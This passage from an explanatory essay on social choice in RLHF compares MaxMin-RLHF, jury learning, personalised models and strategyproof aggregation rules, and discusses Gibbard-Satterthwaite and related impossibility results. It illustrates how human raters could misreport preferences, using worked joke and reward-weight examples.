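The method also inherits maximin's sensitivity to constants added to a group's rewards, which choices cannot reveal. Suppose group 1 gives the sharp joke a reward of 1 and the mild joke 0, while group 2 gives them 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the best policy tells each joke half the time. If we add 1 to both of group 2's rewards, the best policy always tells the sharp joke, because group 1 now has a lower expected reward than group 2 in every mixture that includes the mild joke.

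Even when rewards are comparable, max-min can impose large losses on most users to benefit a small group. Suppose one policy gives 95% of users a reward of 0.90 and the remaining 5% a reward of 0.30, while another gives them 0.32 and 0.31 respectively. Max-min chooses the second policy, which lowers the reward of each user in the majority by 0.58 and raises that of each user in the minority by 0.01. Anyone who thinks that each user's gains and losses should count equally will object. Population-proportional alignment offers minorities some protection without imposing such losses, because it gives a minority's favourite answer some probability but gives no rater extra weight.

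### What came after MaxMin-RLHF

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF served it, and the minority reached rough parity only when it made up about 20% of the raters. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's data, so its reward estimates are least reliable for small groups, which most need protection.

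Their solution learns a set of traits from all the raters and a separate mixture of those traits for each group:

$$\theta_u = B\, w_u$$

The matrix $B$ describes the shared traits, and $w_u$ measures how much each one matters to group $u$. If both groups dislike false statements, for example, the majority's data help the model recognise falsehoods for the minority too. Mukherjee and colleagues report win-rate gains of up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. They keep the max-min objective, however, so better estimates don't remove its conflict with strict Pareto.

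Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, changed the objective instead. They object that max-min discards every other group's reward at each step. Their method tracks a running average $h_g$ of each group's past rewards and gives lagging groups more weight:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

If two groups have averages of 0.6 and 0.8, their weights are 88% and 12%. The combined reward is the logarithm of the mean of $e^{\alpha_g r_g}$ over the groups, or a plain average when the groups' rewards are almost equal. With the weights held fixed, both formulas rise whenever any group's reward rises, so they satisfy strict Pareto for groups.

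Srewa and colleagues tested the method on opinion surveys with three small language models, grouping people by country or by American demographic group. The worst-off group did up to 28% better than under averaging, and overall alignment was higher than under max-min in most configurations. A separate model predicted what each group wanted, so the results also depend on that model's predictions.

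Averaging over groups instead of people gives each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one. If a country with one million users and a country with fifty million each count as one group, a user in the smaller country has fifty times the influence of a user in the larger one. Splitting the larger country into regions would increase its total weight, even if nobody's preferences changed. The developer's choice of groups therefore partly determines how much weight each user gets.

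### Juries and personalised models

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that choice explicit. The developer trains a model to predict how each rater would label an item, then specifies the makeup of a jury. For a joke about a religion, for example, the developer might reserve half the seats for members of that religion. The system draws raters to fill the seats, predicts their votes and combines them. It can repeat the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on one jury.

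Suppose members of the religion make up 10% of raters and prefer the mild joke 80% of the time, while other raters prefer it 30% of the time. The mild joke gets 35% of the pooled vote. On juries of twelve with six seats for each group, it averages 6.6 votes, or 55%. The juries give each member of the religion nine times the influence of a rater outside it, but raters within each group are interchangeable.

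Critics can see the seats and argue about them, which is difficult when weights are hidden in a dataset. But the votes are a model's predictions. If a rater has labelled few items, the prediction may rest mostly on the rater's demographic group, and a dissenting member of the religion could be assigned the opinion the model predicts for members in general. Collecting votes from real people and counting them equally avoids this problem.

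Personalised models avoid the need for a single collective answer where possible. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half the users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other, and the remaining half have the opposite preferences. Any policy that treats all users alike averages a utility of one half, while a policy that gives each type its preferred answer averages 1. Each rater's judgement then counts mainly towards the answers that similar users receive, so neither type has to outvote the other.

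Their coffee experiment suggests that giving everyone a single answer can hurt some groups. Nash learning for the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. Choosing a coffee at random served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did, with a distortion of 1.12 instead of 1.28. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-off group's distortion was 1.74 for random choice, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the method that used group membership. Real users may be harder to sort into groups than personas.

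Personalisation makes aggregation unnecessary for a joke told in private, but some decisions remain collective however well a developer personalises the model. If the assistant for peer reviewers adapts to a reviewer who likes to be harsh, this affects the authors, who are not its users. Instructions for making a weapon affect people who never asked for them. A moderation system must either remove a public post or leave it up, and a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient. New users with no history need a default, and someone has to decide which preferences the model may accommodate.

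### Whose feedback should count

For those shared choices, researchers disagree about who should have a say. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) proposes that developers combine raters' judgements with explicit social choice rules, an approach it calls reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. Even when an explicit rule shows how much each rater counts, the developer may have asked the wrong people.

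*Whose?* distinguishes users, affected people who may not be users, designers, and society in general. It warns that an analysis limited to users can miss harm to others, such as the authors whose papers an assistant helps review. This is a strong objection to counting only the preferences of paid raters or active users, though it doesn't determine how much weight an affected outsider should have.

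Bachmann and colleagues go further and count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, which often includes the general public. They exclude the company that controls the system, because it already has the final say. Advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack the time or technical knowledge to take part. Bachmann and colleagues leave open how to identify the stakeholders in a particular case and how to assess their relative importance.

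Others doubt that counting preferences is the right starting point. *Position* (2026) objects that RLHF treats raters' preferences as coherent and morally correct, and cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who propose aligning models with standards that stakeholders negotiate. Negotiation could settle some disagreements that a vote would leave unresolved. But someone must still choose the negotiators and decide what happens if they fail to agree, so the question of how much weight each person gets remains.

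Bachmann and colleagues propose that stakeholders set the weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. The council also needs a voting rule, and it cannot use weights it has not yet chosen. One vote per member is a reasonable starting point because nobody has yet agreed on a characteristic that would justify unequal votes.

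## Can raters manipulate a rule that is anonymous and Pareto efficient?

Raters can manipulate every anonymous and Pareto efficient rule that names a single winner from three or more answers, if they may hold any preferences. For at least one profile, some rater gets a better result by submitting a false ballot than an honest one. A rule under which this never happens is strategyproof. Lotteries and limits on preferences make strategyproof rules possible, but these rules have other drawbacks.

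### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if raters may submit any ranking and at least three answers can win, every strategyproof resolute rule is a dictatorship. Under a Pareto efficient rule, an answer wins when all raters rank it first, so every answer can win. An anonymous rule for two or more raters has no dictator. So with three or more answers, no anonymous, Pareto efficient and resolute rule is strategyproof.

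A short proof covers the case of two raters and three answers. Suppose an anonymous and Pareto efficient rule were strategyproof. Let rater 1 rank x, y, z and rater 2 rank y, x, z. Pareto efficiency implies that x or y wins. Suppose it is x.

1. Rater 2 switches to y, z, x. Both raters still prefer y to z, so z cannot win. If y won, rater 2 would have gained from this switch when the honest ranking was y, x, z. So x still wins.
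2. Rater 2 now ranks x last. If any other ballot from rater 2 led to a different winner, rater 2 would gain by submitting it. So x wins whatever rater 2 submits.
3. If rater 1's honest ranking is x, z, y, the ballot x, y, z would make x win, so the honest ballot must do so too.

It follows that x wins whenever rater 1 ranks it first and, by anonymity, whenever rater 2 does. (If y had won at the start, the same would hold for y.) Repeating the argument with the other two answers gives a second answer that wins whenever either rater ranks it first. But if the raters each rank a different one of these two answers first, both answers would have to win, which is impossible.

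When there are only two answers and an odd number of raters, majority rule is strategyproof, because a rater who votes for the answer they like less can only help that answer win.

### A false ballot under the Borda count

In the example with the sharp joke (a), the mild joke (b) and the refusal (c), raters 1 to 3 rank a, b, c and raters 4 and 5 rank b, c, a. The table shows what happens if rater 1 falsely puts the mild joke last.

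| Rater 1's ballot | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 6 | 7 | 2 | b wins |
| a, c, b (false) | 6 | 6 | 3 | a and b tie |

If the rule breaks ties in favour of the sharp joke, rater 1's favourite now wins. If it favours the mild joke instead, rater 1 can manipulate a different profile. If rater 4's honest ranking were b, a, c, the sharp and mild jokes would tie at 7 points and the mild joke would win, but rater 1's false ballot would make the sharp joke win 7 to 6.

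False ballots can also defeat the purpose of Pareto efficiency. If raters 1 to 3 all submit a, c, b, the sharp joke wins with 6 points. Raters 4 and 5 like it least, so they might respond with c, b, a. The refusal then wins with 7 points, although all five raters prefer the mild joke to it. The Borda count still satisfies Pareto efficiency, because the condition applies to the submitted ballots, which no longer show the shared preference.

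The theorem does not establish how often such opportunities arise. Rater 1 also needs a fairly good idea of how the others will vote, because putting the mild joke last could help the refusal win.

### Random serial dictatorship

Random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and chooses that rater's favourite answer, is strategyproof. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and an honest ballot then gives the rater the best possible result. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three answers and no ties on ballots, a lottery rule must be a mixture of dictatorships if it never selects an answer that every rater ranks below the same alternative and if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the raters' utilities. Anonymity then requires giving every rater the same chance of being drawn.

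Random serial dictatorship takes the raters in a random order. When raters can report ties, each later rater chooses only among the answers that earlier raters left tied for first. This rule is anonymous and strategyproof, and it never selects a Pareto inefficient answer. The lottery as a whole can still be inefficient, however. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) shows this with four raters and four answers.

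| Rater | Ranking | Effect of replacing the lottery with an even chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, c}, {b, d} | no change |
| 2 | {b, d}, {a, c} | no change |
| 3 | {a, d}, b, c | better |
| 4 | {b, c}, a, d | better |

Of the 24 possible orders of the raters, seven lead to a, seven to b, five to c and five to d. If we move c's probability to b and d's to a, raters 1 and 2 still have an even chance of one of their favourites. Rater 3 swaps a 5/24 chance of the worst answer for the same chance of the second-best, and is indifferent to the other change. Rater 4 gains in the same way. Raters 3 and 4 would therefore prefer the new lottery, and nobody would object to it.

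### The impossibility for lotteries

Brandl and colleagues prove that no lottery rule can be anonymous, neutral, efficient and strategyproof at once when there are at least four raters and four answers and ties are allowed.

The impossibility result uses narrow definitions of inefficiency and manipulation. A lottery counts as inefficient only if another lottery makes somebody better off and nobody worse off under all utilities that fit the rankings. A lie counts as manipulation only if it makes the rater better off under all utilities that fit their honest ranking. A rule can avoid both more easily under these definitions than under broader ones, which makes the impossibility result stronger.

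The proof starts with four raters and four answers. A suitable rule for more raters or answers would also give a rule for this case, because we could add raters who are indifferent to everything and answers that the original raters all rank last. A computer then searched for a rule and found that 94 constraints on 47 profiles were already contradictory. A proof-checking program verified the result.

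Three of the four conditions can often be met together. In general, random serial dictatorship fails only efficiency, maximal lotteries fail only strategyproofness, and ordinary serial dictatorship fails only anonymity. Brandl and colleagues left open whether the impossibility holds without neutrality. Random serial dictatorship does meet all four conditions when there are three or fewer answers, and random dictatorship meets them when ballots contain no ties. A developer could therefore satisfy every condition by making raters rank all the answers without ties, at least if the raters are never indifferent between answers.

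But efficiency in this sense is a weak guarantee. Suppose half the raters rank x, m, z and the other half rank z, m, x. Random dictatorship never selects m, even if every rater finds it almost as good as their favourite.

### Median rules

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that raters may submit any ranking. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, the median rule avoids the theorem's conclusion. Each rater names a favourite, and the middle favourite along the line wins. The five raters' favourites, ordered along the line from refusal to mild joke to sharp joke, are b, b, a, a, a, so the sharp joke wins.

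A rater can move the median only by reporting a favourite on the other side of it, which moves the median further from their true favourite. The rule is therefore strategyproof. It is also Pareto efficient, because at least one rater's favourite lies at the median, and any other answer would be worse for that rater.

Hervé Moulin generalised the rule by adding fixed ballots that the developer chooses in advance. With four raters, for example, one fixed ballot for the mild joke makes five ballots, so there is a middle one. With $n$ raters, $n-1$ fixed ballots for the refusal make the rule choose the most cautious rater's favourite. All these rules are anonymous and strategyproof, and stay Pareto efficient with up to $n-1$ fixed ballots, but the fixed ballots can favour some answers over others.

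If answers differ on several separate issues instead of along one line, raters could vote on each issue independently. According to Stanford's textbook, such rules are strategyproof when a rater's view of one issue doesn't depend on the others, but they generally violate Pareto efficiency.

### Duplicate accounts

Anonymity does not protect a rule against one person voting several times. If the five raters choose between the two jokes by majority vote, the sharp joke wins 3 to 2. If rater 4 opens two more accounts, the mild joke wins 4 to 3. Majority rule is anonymous, Pareto efficient and, with two answers, strategyproof, but a rater can still gain from duplicate accounts, as they can under the median rule.

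Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On Voting Rules Satisfying False-Name-Proofness and Participation*, distinguish two kinds of protection. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by submitting copies of their own ballot, and strongly false-name-proof if nobody gains by submitting extra ballots of any kind. They credit Bu (2013) with a proof that the strong condition implies both strategyproofness and anonymity. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, no resolute and Pareto efficient rule for three or more answers can then satisfy it when preferences are unrestricted. (Their remark that only constant rules can do so goes too far. A rule that chooses the sharp joke if everyone prefers it to the mild one, and otherwise the mild one, is also strongly false-name-proof.)

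False-name-proofness, the weaker condition, implies anonymity when combined with participation, which requires that nobody gain by abstaining. If a rater adds a copy of their ballot, false-name-proofness implies that the new result is no better for them, and participation implies that it is no worse. Without ties, the result must therefore be the same. We can then transfer a ballot to a different person by adding a copy under the new name and deleting the original, and neither step changes the winner.

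This protection has a serious drawback, because the result can depend only on which rankings appear, not on how many raters submitted each. One rule that qualifies goes down a fixed list and chooses the first answer that any rater ranks first. It is anonymous and Pareto efficient, but if the mild joke is at the top of the list, it wins even if only one rater in a thousand ranks it first. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that no neutral resolute rule can meet both conditions.

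Lotteries don't solve the problem either. According to Bonifacio and Fioravanti, Conitzer (2008) found every anonymous and neutral lottery rule that satisfies participation and the strong condition. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks any answer at random. Otherwise it picks two answers at random, chooses the one the raters prefer if they all agree, and flips a coin if they don't. Even if the rule always picks a pair, it gives the five raters the sharp joke with probability 1/3, the mild joke with probability 1/2 and the refusal with probability 1/6, although all five prefer the mild joke to the refusal.

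With single-peaked preferences, the rule that chooses the most cautious rater's favourite is strongly false-name-proof as well as anonymous and Pareto efficient. Extra ballots can only make the result more cautious, and the most cautious rater already gets their favourite. If this rule gives too much power to one person, the developer has to check that each person has only one account, which requires knowing who the raters are even if the rule ignores their names.

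### Strategyproof RLHF and its welfare cost

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a rater can gain by misreporting under both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises total reward. In their example for total reward, rater 1 cares only about one feature and rater 2 only about another. Answer x has half a unit of each feature, and answer y has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Honest reports give x a total of 1 and y 0.75. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the total for x can fall to 0.5, so y wins and rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In another example, one strategic rater reduces total welfare from nearly the maximum to almost zero.

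Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method, meaning one that raters can't manipulate, can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. To see why, suppose each rater has a different favourite worth 1, everyone's second choice is the same answer, worth 0.99, and all other answers are worth almost nothing. With five raters, the shared second choice gives a total of 4.95, while any one rater's favourite gives about 1. But strategyproof lottery rules can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed answers. A dictatorship picks one rater's favourite instead of the shared second choice, and when there are many possible answers, the two fixed ones rarely include it.

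If every rater's utilities run from 0 to 1, random dictatorship achieves this bound, since the selected rater always gets 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that without a common range, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare gain over random answers. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and most others weakly prefer the opposite. However, the loss was limited on the paper's four datasets.

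### A median of reward weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own bound by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, for example making them funnier without making them less respectful. Their method estimates each rater's reward weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data.

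If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. The sign of each feature's median weight determines whether the model produces as much or as little of that feature as possible, and a rater cannot move the median towards their own side by lying. Estimation errors weaken this guarantee. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater would roughly halve this bound.

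The method violates Pareto efficiency, even with perfect data. Suppose each of three features ranges from −1 to 1, and three raters have the following weights.

| | Weights | Reward for (1, 1, 1) | Reward for (−1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | (3, −1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 2 | (−1, 3, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 3 | (−1, −1, 3) | 1 | −1 |
| Median | (−1, −1, −1) | −3 | 3 |

Two of the three raters dislike each feature, so the median tells the model to minimise all three. Every rater would prefer the opposite.

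Adding raters does not necessarily improve the method's choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the method approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but their proof treats the median weight as an estimate of the mean, and the two can differ in a population of any size. If a large population were split equally among the three sets of weights in the table, the method would still choose the policy that everyone considers worse. The claim is more likely to hold when weights are distributed symmetrically around their mean.

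### Exaggeration in pooled training

Raters can also gain by exaggerating in pooled RLHF. *Algorithmic Impact* proves this for linear rewards and noisy labels, under the conditions where the pooled model's impact is an average of the raters' separate impacts. Suppose five raters each supply the same number of labels on a question with two possible answers, and one of them would honestly choose x 60% of the time. By always choosing x instead, that rater would raise the model's probability of giving x by eight percentage points. Exaggerating more always helps the rater a little more, so there is no best report.

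If raters already choose their preferred answer every time, they cannot exaggerate their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that pooled training then approaches a strategyproof rule, which is equivalent to random dictatorship if each rater's share of the labels is the same on every question. This is consistent with the Borda example because the result concerns a model that chooses between two answers with the fitted probabilities. If the developer instead trains the model always to give the highest-scoring of three or more answers, the Borda order can determine the result, and a rater can benefit from giving false labels even if honest raters would always choose their preferred answer.

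### Limits on what a group can gain

Instead of removing every incentive to lie, a developer could limit how much influence a group can gain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, which introduced population-proportional alignment, calls such a limit population-bounded manipulability. Let $w$ be the share of raters who honestly rank an answer first. However they change their ballots, the probability of that answer may not exceed

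$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0, \quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

If both constants are one half, for example, a group of 40% of raters could raise its favourite's probability to at most 70%, and only a group that includes everyone could make its favourite certain. The Borda count and maximal lotteries violate this condition for all permitted constants, while the population-proportional rule satisfies it for some.

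A rater can still gain by misreporting under this condition. Suppose two raters rank x, m, z and two rank z, m, x. The population-proportional rule gives each answer a probability of one third. If one of the first two raters falsely ranks m last, the probabilities of x, m and z become 40%, 20% and 40%. This rater gains if they value m at less than the average of x and z. Even if both of the first two raters do this, x gets only 50%, which is their true share of the panel.

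These results describe what strategic raters could do, but none is based on observed manipulation of RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might misreport to promote narratives they favour, and Stanford's textbook says that annotators may label strategically if they expect to benefit. Paid raters who supply a tiny fraction of the labels and never use the model probably have little reason to misreport. The risk seems greater when raters are also users with strong views about the model's answers, especially if they can coordinate or open several accounts.
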